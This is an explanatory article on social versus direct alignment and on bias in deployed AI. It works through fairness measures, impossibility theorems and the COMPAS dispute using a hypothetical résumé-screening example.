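# Social alignment in AI systems and the obstacles to reducing bias in deployed models

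## What social alignment means and how it bears on bias

An AI system is socially aligned when it serves the goals of everyone it affects, not only those of the organisation that runs it. Systems fall short of this in many ways, from intrusive surveillance to lost jobs. One of the most common is bias, where systems that sort, score or describe people treat some groups unfairly. This has proved hard to reduce in systems already in use.

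Suppose an employer receives four thousand applications for forty posts and buys software that scores each résumé and rejects everyone below a cut-off before a recruiter looks at them. The software uses a model, a mathematical function that turns the contents of a résumé into a score. The company that sells the software, called the developer, fitted the model to training data, perhaps ten years of old résumés with a record of whom recruiters hired, so that new résumés score well when they resemble the old successful ones. The employer is called the deployer because it uses the system on people. The applicants are affected by the result, but they did not choose the software and may not know that it exists.

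Suppose the software passes half of the men who apply and a third of the women. Sex is one of the traits, along with race, age and disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment, and people who share such a trait make up a protected group. The gap in pass rates is a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors. It may be justified, for example if the jobs require a licence that fewer of the women hold and the requirement is sensible. A disparity counts as bias once someone judges it unjustified by a standard they are willing to state, so two people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the tool is biased. A difference in treatment can also be bias even when the totals are equal. For example, the same résumé might score lower under a woman's name, while other quirks of the model happen to offset the effect across the pool.

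Sometimes they do agree, but the bias remains because the people responsible for the tool either cannot remove it or have too little reason to. Better methods help only a developer who is trying to remove the bias. When a developer is not trying, the pressure has to come from customers, courts or regulators. The theory of social alignment offers a way to tell these situations apart, although an untidy one.

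### Direct and social alignment

"AI alignment" usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ask who "we" are. Under definitions such as that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, but Korinek and Balwit observe that the operator may want something that harms other people. They therefore call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else, and socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

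"Operator" here means whoever creates, runs and controls the system. Korinek and Balwit treat these roles as one party for simplicity, but in the hiring example they are split between the employer and the developer. The employer may want a fair tool but have no access to the model, while the developer has access but never meets an applicant.

Korinek and Balwit base their account of how alignment fails on the economics of delegation, in which a principal (such as an employer) gives a task to an agent (such as an employee). Economists usually take both parties' goals as given and ask what incentives would make the agent serve the principal. With an AI system, the principal gets to set the agent's goals, and three things have to go right. The principal has to identify her own goals, which is harder than it sounds because people hold many goals at once and weigh them without noticing. She then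 has to convey those goals in a form the machine can use, and the system has to carry them out. Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure to convey goals with a man who tells his phone late one evening to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls his boss and wakes him.

The employer with four thousand applications wants good staff. Identifying that goal means deciding what good staff are, for instance people who stay or people who sell, and whether the goal includes a fair hearing for applicants. Conveying it means finding something in the records to which a developer can fit a model, but the records show whom recruiters hired, which is different from who is good staff. Carrying it out means scoring résumés from people who may differ greatly from those in the records. Bias can enter at any of these steps. Social alignment changes only the first step, because the goals to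 identify are those of everyone the system affects, including applicants. It therefore has every problem of direct alignment, plus the problem of identifying this wider set of goals.

Direct and social alignment differ in practice because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who did not agree to them and are neither compensated nor charged for them. Factory smoke is the standard example. For AI, Korinek and Balwit list surveillance, the manipulation of consumers, echo chambers that damage democratic debate, falling wages where machines replace workers, and systems that discriminate unfairly when they evaluate applicants for jobs or loans. A good applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may lose months of wages. The employer loses one good candidate out of many and will probably never know it, and the developer loses nothing unless somebody complains.

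Some externalities are benefits, as when a tool for scientific discovery is worth far more to the public than to its developer. Korinek and Balwit want operators to take the harmful ones into account rather than eliminate them, so that the balance of good and bad effects is the one society would choose. For example, two companies that compete using AI systems cause each other heavy losses, and society allows this because the competition benefits consumers. Similarly, every rejection in hiring, even a fair one, harms somebody who did not agree to it. The concept of an externality therefore explains whom a biased tool harms and why its owner may not mind, but identifying the unfair rejections also requires knowing what society wants.

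### What society would have to agree on

Korinek and Balwit begin with a benchmark, ideal social alignment, which makes two assumptions. The first is that society has a complete set of preferences, so that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second is that society itself builds, runs and fully controls the AI system. Society is then the operator, so social alignment is the same as direct alignment. A perfectly altruistic operator, one who gives other people's welfare the same weight as his own, would produce the same result. But if his idea of what society wants differs from what it does want, he becomes a well-intentioned dictator.

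Economists often express complete preferences through a social welfare function, a formula that gives every option a score. The choice of formula can change which option ranks highest. In a made-up example, two screening tools are scored by how well each party does. The first gives the employer 10, majority applicants 6 and minority applicants 1, while the second gives them 7, 5 and 4. A utilitarian function adds up the scores, so the first tool ranks higher, by 17 to 16. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the score of the worst-off party, so the second ranks higher, by 4 to 1. Korinek and Balwit expect such formulas to appeal to AI developers, who already train systems by maximising a number, and they warn that a bad formula does harm even when its author means well. A formula of this kind may also leave out considerations other than results, such as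 a duty not to judge people by their race even where doing so would raise the total.

Asking people for their preferences may not reveal a consistent preference for society as a whole, a problem Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank three options: keep the screener (A), adjust it (B), or go back to reading every résumé (C). One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The committee's preferences are circular, so it has no favourite option.

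Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty of combining people's preferences is not specific to majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent social ranking. If the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings, puts A above B whenever everyone does, and orders A and B based only on how people order those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. People may still happen to agree, which leaves nothing to reconcile. A utilitarian sum avoids the theorem by also using how strongly each person feels on a common scale, though nobody has a dependable way to measure that. But no general procedure short of dictatorship can meet Arrow's conditions and give an AI developer a full list of society's preferences from individual rankings alone.

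Korinek and Balwit fall back on a partial ranking. People who cannot agree on how to rank B and C may still agree that A is better than both. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial ordering. A system counts as socially aligned if its choices conform to this ordering, and as misaligned if it makes a choice where society generally agrees that it would have chosen otherwise. A choice between options that the ordering leaves unranked cannot violate it. Requiring near-universal agreement instead of unanimity can narrow the gaps. Korinek and Balwit give the example of active discrimination against minorities, which they expect society as a whole to reject despite a few dissenters.

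There are two kinds of gaps. In some, people are content to leave the choice open. For example, a firm can design its product as it likes if it follows the rules. In others, people are in conflict, and whatever the operator does will anger somebody. Korinek and Balwit see resolving these conflicts as a main task of governance. They mention rights as a common way to do this, since a right fixes a few entitlements and leaves the rest open. They add that agreement tends to shrink as the group grows. A company may agree on a fairly full ranking, a country on a sparser one, and humanity as a whole perhaps on only a few items.

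### Two diagnoses of one biased screener

Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two hypothetical developers. Ted builds a résumé screener and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the system to be free of racial bias. It still makes biased decisions because it picks up proxies for race, such as name, address and school. Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network to keep users engaged. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but carries on anyway. Ted's case is a failure of direct alignment because his system doesn't do what he wanted. Mark's system does what he wanted but harms society, so his case is a failure of social alignment.

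Later they retell Mark's story and change only his attitude, so that the polarisation now dismays him. The software and its effect on the public stay the same, but the case becomes a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

The classification of Ted's screener looks odd in light of later passages. Unfair discrimination in hiring is on the list of externalities, which are supposed to mark social misalignment, and the conclusion of *Aligned with Whom?* counts "automated decision systems with biases against disadvantaged groups" among the social alignment failures of recent years. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) use the term "social value misalignment" for all their examples, regardless of what the makers intended. These include language systems that tie occupations to gender stereotypes, racially biased parole recommendations,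 and facial analysis that works poorly for women and for people who are not white.

A system can be both socially and directly misaligned, because the first label describes its results and the second describes how they came about. Ted's screener is socially misaligned because it harms applicants in a way that society broadly condemns. It is also directly misaligned because its maker did not want that harm. If the developer had known about the harm and not cared, the screener would be only socially misaligned. A deployed system may therefore be biased because its maker wants to remove the bias and cannot, or because its maker could remove it, or at least try, but has too little reason to.

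Real cases are harder to classify than Ted's and Mark's. Nobody can infer a developer's attitude from the system, and any developer who is asked will claim to have been like Ted. The developer's response to evidence of bias is more informative. If Ted learns that his screener disfavours Black applicants and starts repairing it, the first diagnosis stands. If the repair would cost him a quarter's revenue and he leaves the screener as it is, he has become like Mark, even though the code hasn't changed.

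Korinek and Balwit remark that an operator may be unaware of a harm and may lack "sufficient incentives to find out", and that a lack of transparency makes harms easier to cover up. Ted dropped one column from his data and apparently did not check the results by race, which would have exposed the problem. He did not know that he had to check, but he could have done so, and he probably would have thought of it if he had stood to lose from a biased screener. This kind of ignorance can look like inability to the developer, but it often comes from a lack of incentive.

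Whether a bias can be removed also depends partly on what people are willing to give up. Very little about a hiring tool is strictly impossible to change, since the employer could always switch it off and read the résumés. When developers say they cannot remove a bias, they generally mean they cannot do so while keeping the speed, accuracy or low cost that made the tool worth having. Whether that is a good reason to leave the bias in place depends on how much weight one gives to the people it affects, and an operator who bears none of their losses will tend to give them little.

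*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also starts from the economics of delegation. It locates misalignment along three axes: whether the system's formal objective captures the real goal, how much the people in charge can see of what the system does, and whose goals count. The contrast between Ted and Mark leaves out the second axis, information. In economic theory, a principal with full information can write a contract that makes even a self-interested agent behave, while a principal who cannot see what is going on may get poor results even from an agent who shares her goals entirely. In hiring, this suggests that better information about how a screener treats each group would help under either diagnosis. Ted could act on it if he were able and willing, and if he were unwilling, applicants and regulators could use it to give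 him a reason to act.

Society has mostly governed AI by imposing norms on operators and relying on them to pass those norms on to their systems. This works only if the operator respects the norms and can make the system follow them. When either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit argue, society should impose some norms on the AI system directly, such as a requirement that it be unbiased. This requirement would limit misconduct by a company that pursues profit regardless of the consequences, and give a well-meaning but inexperienced entrepreneur a set of best practices. They add that an algorithm can be easier to hold to such a norm than people are, since it used to be hard to establish whether individual loan officers were biased.

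### Other meanings of alignment

Korinek and Balwit's terms have not become standard. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, sort the uses of "alignment" in machine-learning research into three ideals. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers or users want, which is close to direct alignment. Takeover avoidance concerns very capable future systems that might pursue undesirable goals beyond human control. Under the third ideal, social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people deploy it, "*create*, *perpetuate*, or *exacerbate* undesirable societal trends".

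Social judiciousness overlaps with social alignment but is stricter in one respect. Korinek and Balwit's definition compares a system's choices with what society generally agrees on, whereas a system fails the test of social judiciousness if it merely perpetuates an undesirable trend. A screener that faithfully copied an employer's biased hiring would fail even if it were no worse than the recruiters it replaced. Jha and colleagues stress that researchers in this tradition assess a model together with the social relations around it, so the same model could pass in one setting and fail in another. The definition relies on an external standard for which trends are undesirable but, like Korinek and Balwit's, does not specify who sets that standard.

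Jha and colleagues name two sources of harm from AI. "Training data conservatism" covers undesirable behaviour that a model picks up from biased, unrepresentative or unreliable data. "Malicious use" covers powerful or ill-intentioned actors who use AI to get what they want. Across both, they distinguish harms from incompetence, where a system does its task badly, from harms from misdirected competence, where it does the task well but the task itself is harmful. They classify predictive policing, in which models learn shallow or biased associations from their data, as a harm from incompetence.

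The distinction between incompetence and misdirected competence does not quite match the one between "cannot" and "has too little reason". A model may be incompetent with women's résumés because better data would have cost money and nobody asked for it. The harm then comes from incompetence but persists because of indifference, which has no clear place in the scheme. Jha and colleagues mention developers' blind spots and systems deployed with too little caution, but the two sources they define are bad data and bad actors. A careless deployer who means no harm fits neither category, and is probably more common in hiring than a bad actor.

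They give one example in which the source of bias one has in mind matters a good deal. Researchers found that commercial facial recognition, including IBM's, performed worse on darker-skinned people, of whom the training data had too few examples. IBM had also tested facial recognition software within the New York police department. People working on bias may disagree about what to do here. Those who see a data problem will want more dark-skinned faces in the training set, but those who worry about how the police will use the tool may think a version that recognises dark-skinned people more accurately is worse.

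In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined how often researchers say which alignment problem they mean. They started with 37,260 entries published between 2022 and early August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They kept the 1,089 that had an English abstract and at least two matches for keywords such as "align", "value" and "prefer", then used automatic topic clusters to discard unrelated papers. Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790. They judged 497 to be about alignment, and 281 of those to be about its social side and text alone. For each of the 281, they recorded the alignment target, meaning the behaviour the researchers wanted from the system. A paper could have several labels.

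The students labelled 69 papers, about one in four, "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not clearly state a target. This was the most common label, followed by safety (62), cultural alignment (33), social and demographic factors (32) and personalisation (31). Bias and fairness had 19, but this understates the interest in bias, because an automatic grouping of the same abstracts by vocabulary put 45 papers in a cluster about bias, truthfulness and stereotypes. The count of 69 probably overstates how many papers are vague, since a paper can state its target clearly in the body but not in the abstract. The students also did not always agree on their judgements. In a second trial round, after discussion, their agreement was 0.80 on whether a paper was about alignment and 0.73 on whether it had a social side, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

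Dönmez and Falenska also criticise the bias literature based on a close reading of selected papers rather than abstracts. These papers often make clear what they measure, such as whether a model gives different answers about different groups, but they frequently don't say why a given difference is wrong. In terms of the hiring example, they report disparities and call them bias without giving the standard by which a disparity counts as bias. Dönmez and Falenska ask authors to say what they are aligning, to what, and for whom. They also recommend distinguishing fairness, a behaviour one might want from a system, from the values or norms that make it worth wanting.

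### Whether "society's goals" can guide anyone

The vagueness may lie in the idea of social alignment itself rather than in careless abstracts. LaCroix makes the most forceful case against the idea, arguing that the set of preferences people all share shrinks quickly as more people are counted, and is effectively empty for humanity as a whole. Everybody endorses justice, fairness and welfare, but these words are too coarse to serve as an objective for a machine. Aligning AI with the values of humanity is therefore "impossible at any meaningful level of granularity". A system can only be aligned with particular people, to some degree, and may be misaligned with others. LaCroix thinks the useful question is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

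Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering is in effect an answer to this, as is Gabriel and Ghazavi's proposal that AI systems embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives the systems affect. Gabriel and Ghazavi accept that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, and they look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people can support from different starting points. They acknowledge that although published ethics guidelines for AI converge on a few values, including justice and fairness, the people who draft them are not representative of those affected. They also acknowledge that a widely endorsed principle can be bad. In the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of people's intuitions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an emergency, participants in some countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher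 status.

One way to test the objection is to see how many cases involving the screener "society's goals" can decide. Suppose two applicants send in identical résumés, one under a name common among white Americans and one under a name common among Black Americans, and the tool passes only the first. Hardly anyone would defend this, so the case falls within the partial ordering and gives the employer guidance. Now suppose the tool treats identical résumés identically but gives weight to unbroken employment, and as a result passes fewer women. There is no general agreement on whether the employer should drop that criterion if doing so makes the scores slightly worse at predicting performance, or on how much worse they may get, and both sides will use the word "fairness".

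American policy shows how deep the disagreement goes. Since 1978, federal guidelines on employee selection have said that an employer may have to justify a large gap between groups' selection rates, regardless of intent. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account, and the government's personnel office, OPM, removed all references to them from its own hiring regulations. Developers cannot derive a consistent instruction from officials who required employers to look into disparities and later officials who regard that requirement as a source of discrimination.

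So LaCroix is right that social alignment cannot supply a complete specification, though Korinek and Balwit never claimed that it could. It can still identify clear violations, which include much documented bias, such as a face recogniser that fails on dark skin or a parole tool that repeats old racial patterns. In contested cases, the honest course is to choose a standard, state it, and let the people affected dispute it. The vagueness also matters for the second diagnosis, because where society has not settled on a standard, a deployer with little wish to change can adopt whichever one the tool already meets.

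### The basic measures

Any such standard needs numbers, and most of the measures in use come from simple counts. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and we know which of them would do the job well. In group A, 30 are suited to the job. The screener invites 24 of them and 6 unsuited applicants, and rejects the other 30. In group B, 16 are suited. The screener invites 12 of them and 3 unsuited applicants, and rejects the other 25.

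| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of applicants whom the tool invites | 30/60 = 50% | 15/40 = 37.5% |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Four-fifths rule | An impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny | Passes | Calls for scrutiny |
| Base rate | Share of applicants who are in fact suited | 30/60 = 50% | 16/40 = 40% |
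| Precision | Share of invited applicants who are suited | 24/30 = 80% | 12/15 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unsuited applicants whom the tool invites | 6/30 = 20% | 3/24 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | Share of suited applicants whom the tool rejects | 6/30 = 20% | 4/16 = 25% |

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 guidelines. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has been preparing to rescind its part in them as well. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The ratio remains a common yardstick whatever happens to the rule, but it is imprecise when the numbers are small. If the screener had invited one more person from group B, that group's selection rate would have been 40% and the ratio 0.80, so nobody would have had to look further.

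The screener's developer can argue that it is unbiased because its precision is the same in both groups, so an invitation is equally good evidence that a candidate is suitable in either group. A suitable applicant from group B can argue that it is biased because it rejects one in four suitable applicants from her group and only one in five from group A. Both have the figures right. A different tool might satisfy both of them, but when base rates differ, as they do here, no tool that invites a mixture of suitable and unsuitable people can give both groups the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate.

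An employer can calculate the selection rates and the impact ratio from its own records. It can estimate precision later, from how the people it invited and hired turn out. The base rate and both error rates depend on how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, which the employer can't observe because it rejected them.

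## Choosing a standard of fairness

Someone has to decide which disparity the résumé screener must not show before anyone can say whether it is biased. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report in *I think this is fair* that experts have proposed 109 fairness measures, with more than 20 in wide use. The best known are versions of four requirements: equal selection rates, equal error rates, equal precision, and similar treatment of similar individuals.

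### Four standards

A screener with equal selection rates invites the same share of each group. The best argument for this standard is that an employer can check it without knowing who would have done the job well. Where records of merit are thin or come from prejudiced managers, a standard that ignores them may be the safest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. The standard suits medical diagnosis badly. If a disease is twice as common in women, a good test should flag more women, and a doctor could equalise the rates only by missing sick women or alarming healthy men. The standard also does not govern whom the tool picks within each group, so an employer could choose men carefully and women at random and still meet it.

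Under equal error rates, suited applicants face the same risk of rejection whatever their group, and unsuited applicants have the same chance of being accepted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) write in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if harmless people in one group get higher risk scores than harmless people in another, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This standard suits decisions in which a mistake seriously harms the person, such as detention or a fraud investigation. In hiring, the worst mistake for applicants is the rejection of someone suited, so it may be enough to equalise only the false negative rate, a weaker standard known as equal opportunity. Both standards require data on true outcomes, which an employer lacks for the applicants it rejected.

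Equal precision makes an invitation equally good evidence in every group. Calibration is the matching property for scores. It requires that about 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be suited, in each group separately. Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration by arguing that if a score of 70% meant 70% for men and 50% for women, a recruiter who noticed would have a clear incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently. The standard therefore suits scores that a person reads alongside other evidence, as doctors and judges do. It does less for the people being scored, since a suited applicant who is rejected gains nothing from the reliability of other people's invitations.

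These three standards compare group averages, so they don't help a rejected applicant who wants to know why someone just like her got through. The natural standard for her complaint is to treat similar individuals similarly. One version, counterfactual fairness as Luo and colleagues define it, requires that a person's result stay the same when only the protected trait changes. It suits cases with an obvious comparison, such as two identical résumés under different names. In other cases, it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Deciding whether a woman with five years' experience and a two-year gap resembles a man with five unbroken years largely means deciding whether the screener should count gaps at all. Changing only the trait also misses proxies. Ted's screener in Korinek and Balwit's example isn't given anyone's race, so it passes this test but still makes racially biased decisions.

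### Why the standards conflict

When base rates differ, the standards for groups get in each other's way, and a little algebra shows why. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for precision (statisticians call it positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN are suited, and the tool invites a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct invitations. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong invitations for each correct one. At a precision of 0.8, for example, that is one wrong invitation for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrong invitations by the number of unsuited people, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

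FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate 0.2 in both groups. The last two factors are then 0.25 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.2. A base rate of 0.5 makes the first factor 1, so the false positive rate is 0.20. A base rate of 0.2 makes the first factor 0.25, so the false positive rate is 0.05. The same result in counts, with 1,000 applicants per group:

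| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suited and invited | 400 | 160 |
| Suited and rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuited applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unsuited and invited | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuited and rejected | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
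| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

An unsuited applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an invitation as one from group B. In hiring, this error benefits the applicant. If the tool selected people for detention instead, a harmless member of group A would be four times as likely to be detained as a harmless member of group B.

The developer can shift the gap between the groups from one measure to another. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision would mean rejecting 400 of the group's 500 suited applicants, a false negative rate of 80%. Giving group B the same error rates as group A would mean inviting 160 unsuited people along with 160 suited ones, which would lower precision in group B to 50%. The tool could also equalize selection rates by inviting 200 people from each group, 160 of them suited. Precision would stay at 80%, but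 the tool would reject 68% of the suited applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B.

There are two exceptions: all the measures can match if the groups have equal base rates, or if prediction is perfect and there are no errors to distribute. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these are the only exceptions for risk scores under three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and people who turn out negative also have the same average score in both groups. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human recruiters as well as to software.

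*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recalls that researchers on educational and employment tests had run into the same difficulty by the 1970s. The paper proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three group standards across its whole range. (The constraint is slightly looser at a single cut-off, which is how the 200 invitations per group could have equal precision.) It also proves that a tool can pass any finite checklist of measures and still fail another measure, if the groups' data differ at all. This second result is less serious than it sounds, because the proof treats every difference between the groups as unfair, including ones that nobody would mind, such as a difference in the average length of résumés. It is still a good reason to be wary of a fairness certificate based on a list of passed tests.

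### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The company Northpointe developed the score, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

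| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged nearly twice the share of Black defendants as of white ones, and among those with a new arrest, it had more often failed to flag white defendants. Northpointe argued in reply that a flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whether Black or white, and that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that its statistical model had allowed for that difference. Among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record, Black defendants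 were 45% more likely to get a higher score. But this analysis still compares people with the same later record, so it applies ProPublica's standard with more controls and would not persuade anyone who preferred Northpointe's.

Both sides had their main figures roughly right. Chouldechova pointed out that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a score with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The size of the gap can vary, however. If precision and false negative rates had both been equal, these base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, and the false negative rates also differed widely. Equal precision therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but not necessarily the imbalance that COMPAS had.

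Chouldechova also worked out how the imbalance affects sentencing if a high score brings a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants equals the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, if a high score added twelve months, these Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. When a score is used to decide punishments, this difference seems to matter more than the convenience of a judge who wants each score to mean the same thing for both groups.

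*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds, but the base rates and precision in the table are too high.

### Ways around the conflict

One reply to the impossibility result is that fairness measures need not be satisfied exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that developers can pursue several measures at once, often without sacrificing accuracy. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers who allowed small disparities found many models that nearly satisfied measures that conflict in theory.

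Whether this works depends on how far apart the base rates are. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, again with 1,000 applicants per group. The tool invites 400 of 500 suited and 90 of 500 unsuited applicants in group A, and 320 of 400 suited and 90 of 600 unsuited applicants in group B. The false negative rate is 20% in both groups, the false positive rates are 18% and 15%, and precision is 82% and 78%. Most people would call that close enough. With base rates of 50% and 20%, matching the error rates left precision at 80% in one group and 50% in the other, and spreading a gap of that size over several measures still leaves large differences. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Even where good compromises exist, the developer has to find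 them, which *The Possibility of Fairness* leaves as an open problem, and someone has to decide how small a disparity is acceptable.

Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong. COMPAS data record arrests, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the measured gap in base rates will differ from the real one. The real conflict could then be milder or worse than it looks, and every measure that relies on the recorded outcome becomes doubtful. Equal selection rates avoid this problem because they don't use the outcome.

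Institutions can also keep the score and change how they use it. Chouldechova mentions a risk score that the federal courts use to decide how much supervision and support to give people after conviction. When a high score leads to help, a false positive is no longer a punishment, and the concern becomes more about people who needed help but scored too low. An employer could similarly give borderline applicants a short work test instead of rejecting them. The disparity in scores would remain, but it would have smaller consequences.

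Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, take this idea further. Base rates partly reflect choices that people make with the consequences in mind, such as whether to comply with a rule. In their model, an institution first randomises some decisions until both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until equal shares of both comply. With error rates and base rates both equal, precision is equal too, which removes the conflict. However, the same decision may then carry different consequences in different groups, such as a larger fine for the same failed inspection. Penn and Patty note that societies already accept something like this in means-tested benefits and in fines that rise with income. Fines that differed by race would be much harder to defend. The method also requires an outcome that people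 can change by trying, so it could work for tax compliance but not for a disease.

### Who chooses

People generally agree that discrimination is wrong, but not on whether fairness requires equal error rates or equal precision, and statistics cannot settle the question. Penn and Patty observe that in many situations equal error rates benefit one group and equal precision another, and that neither measure shows whose errors matter or how much harm they do. Someone therefore has to choose between the measures, and that choice determines which people bear the mistakes.

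At present, the developer's technical staff usually choose the standard of fairness. Luo and colleagues report that these experts have few clear guidelines. They pick measures that are popular and easy to compute, or reuse their organisation's previous choice, and often apply one measure to every trait. Nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single measure. Developers understand the trade-offs best, but they also have a product to defend, and Northpointe unsurprisingly preferred precision. Developers who say that no tool can satisfy every measure are usually right, but that does not explain why a particular tool fails most of them, or why nobody outside the company knows which one it was supposed to meet.

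The deployer knows more about how mistakes affect people, and it can change the decision as well as the score or choose not to use the tool. Amsterdam did all this with Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) reports that a citizen council on work and income advised on its design and use. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of a journalistic investigation, the city revised the algorithm after tests showed bias, then scrapped it after a live pilot still showed some biases, including one against women. A private employer has weaker reasons to take such steps for applicants it will never meet.

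Legislators have the best claim to settle a conflict between groups, since they answer to all of them, but their rules tend to be blunt. The 0.8 threshold for selection rates has become a common general test of fairness, even for decisions such as credit, where equal selection rates may be the wrong standard. The law may also change with the government where a country is divided, as the United States is over disparate impact.

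Luo and colleagues asked members of the public, the people whom such systems judge, to make choices usually left to experts. Participants worked with a model that rated applicants in a German credit dataset as good or bad risks. They chose which features to check for bias, which measure to apply to each, and how much disparity to tolerate. The analysis covers 26 people, who made 128 pairings of a feature with a measure. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), followed by measures of their own design (28) and equal opportunity (20). Nobody chose equal selection rates, one of the measures that experts use most. Participants picked six features on average, and most used different measures for different features. The features they picked included whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

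In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to write their own fairness criteria with help from a researcher and an interactive tool. The participants produced 47 criteria. The largest category, with 18, concerned which information the model may use and how much weight it may give that information, which none of the usual group measures covers. Ten of these banned certain features from the training data, as Ted did. Eight others joined existing measures with "and", so that the model had to pass all of them, though a useful model may not be able to.

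These were small studies of one kind of decision, with volunteers recruited through a university. People might well want equal selection rates for jobs even if they don't for loans. Their answers also seem to depend on how the question is asked. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025) found that people who first received an ethical framework based on utility, meaning how much the decisions benefit or harm those affected, chose different measures from people who did not. Experts' preferences also depend on habit and training, so these limits are not a reason to leave the choice to them. But a deployer who consults applicants should show them what each candidate rule would do, including how many suitable people from each group it would reject, before asking which they prefer.

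## How bias gets into a system

When a résumé-screening tool fails the chosen standard, the employer has to find out why, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. If the tool rejects too many suitable women, the developer may have built it to predict the wrong thing, or trained it on records that reflect recruiters' prejudices or include very few women. Some items on a résumé may also reveal the applicant's sex, or the employer may have chosen a bad cut-off. Collecting more women's résumés helps if the data include too few women, but if recruiters wrongly rejected most of those women, it adds more examples of the same mistake.

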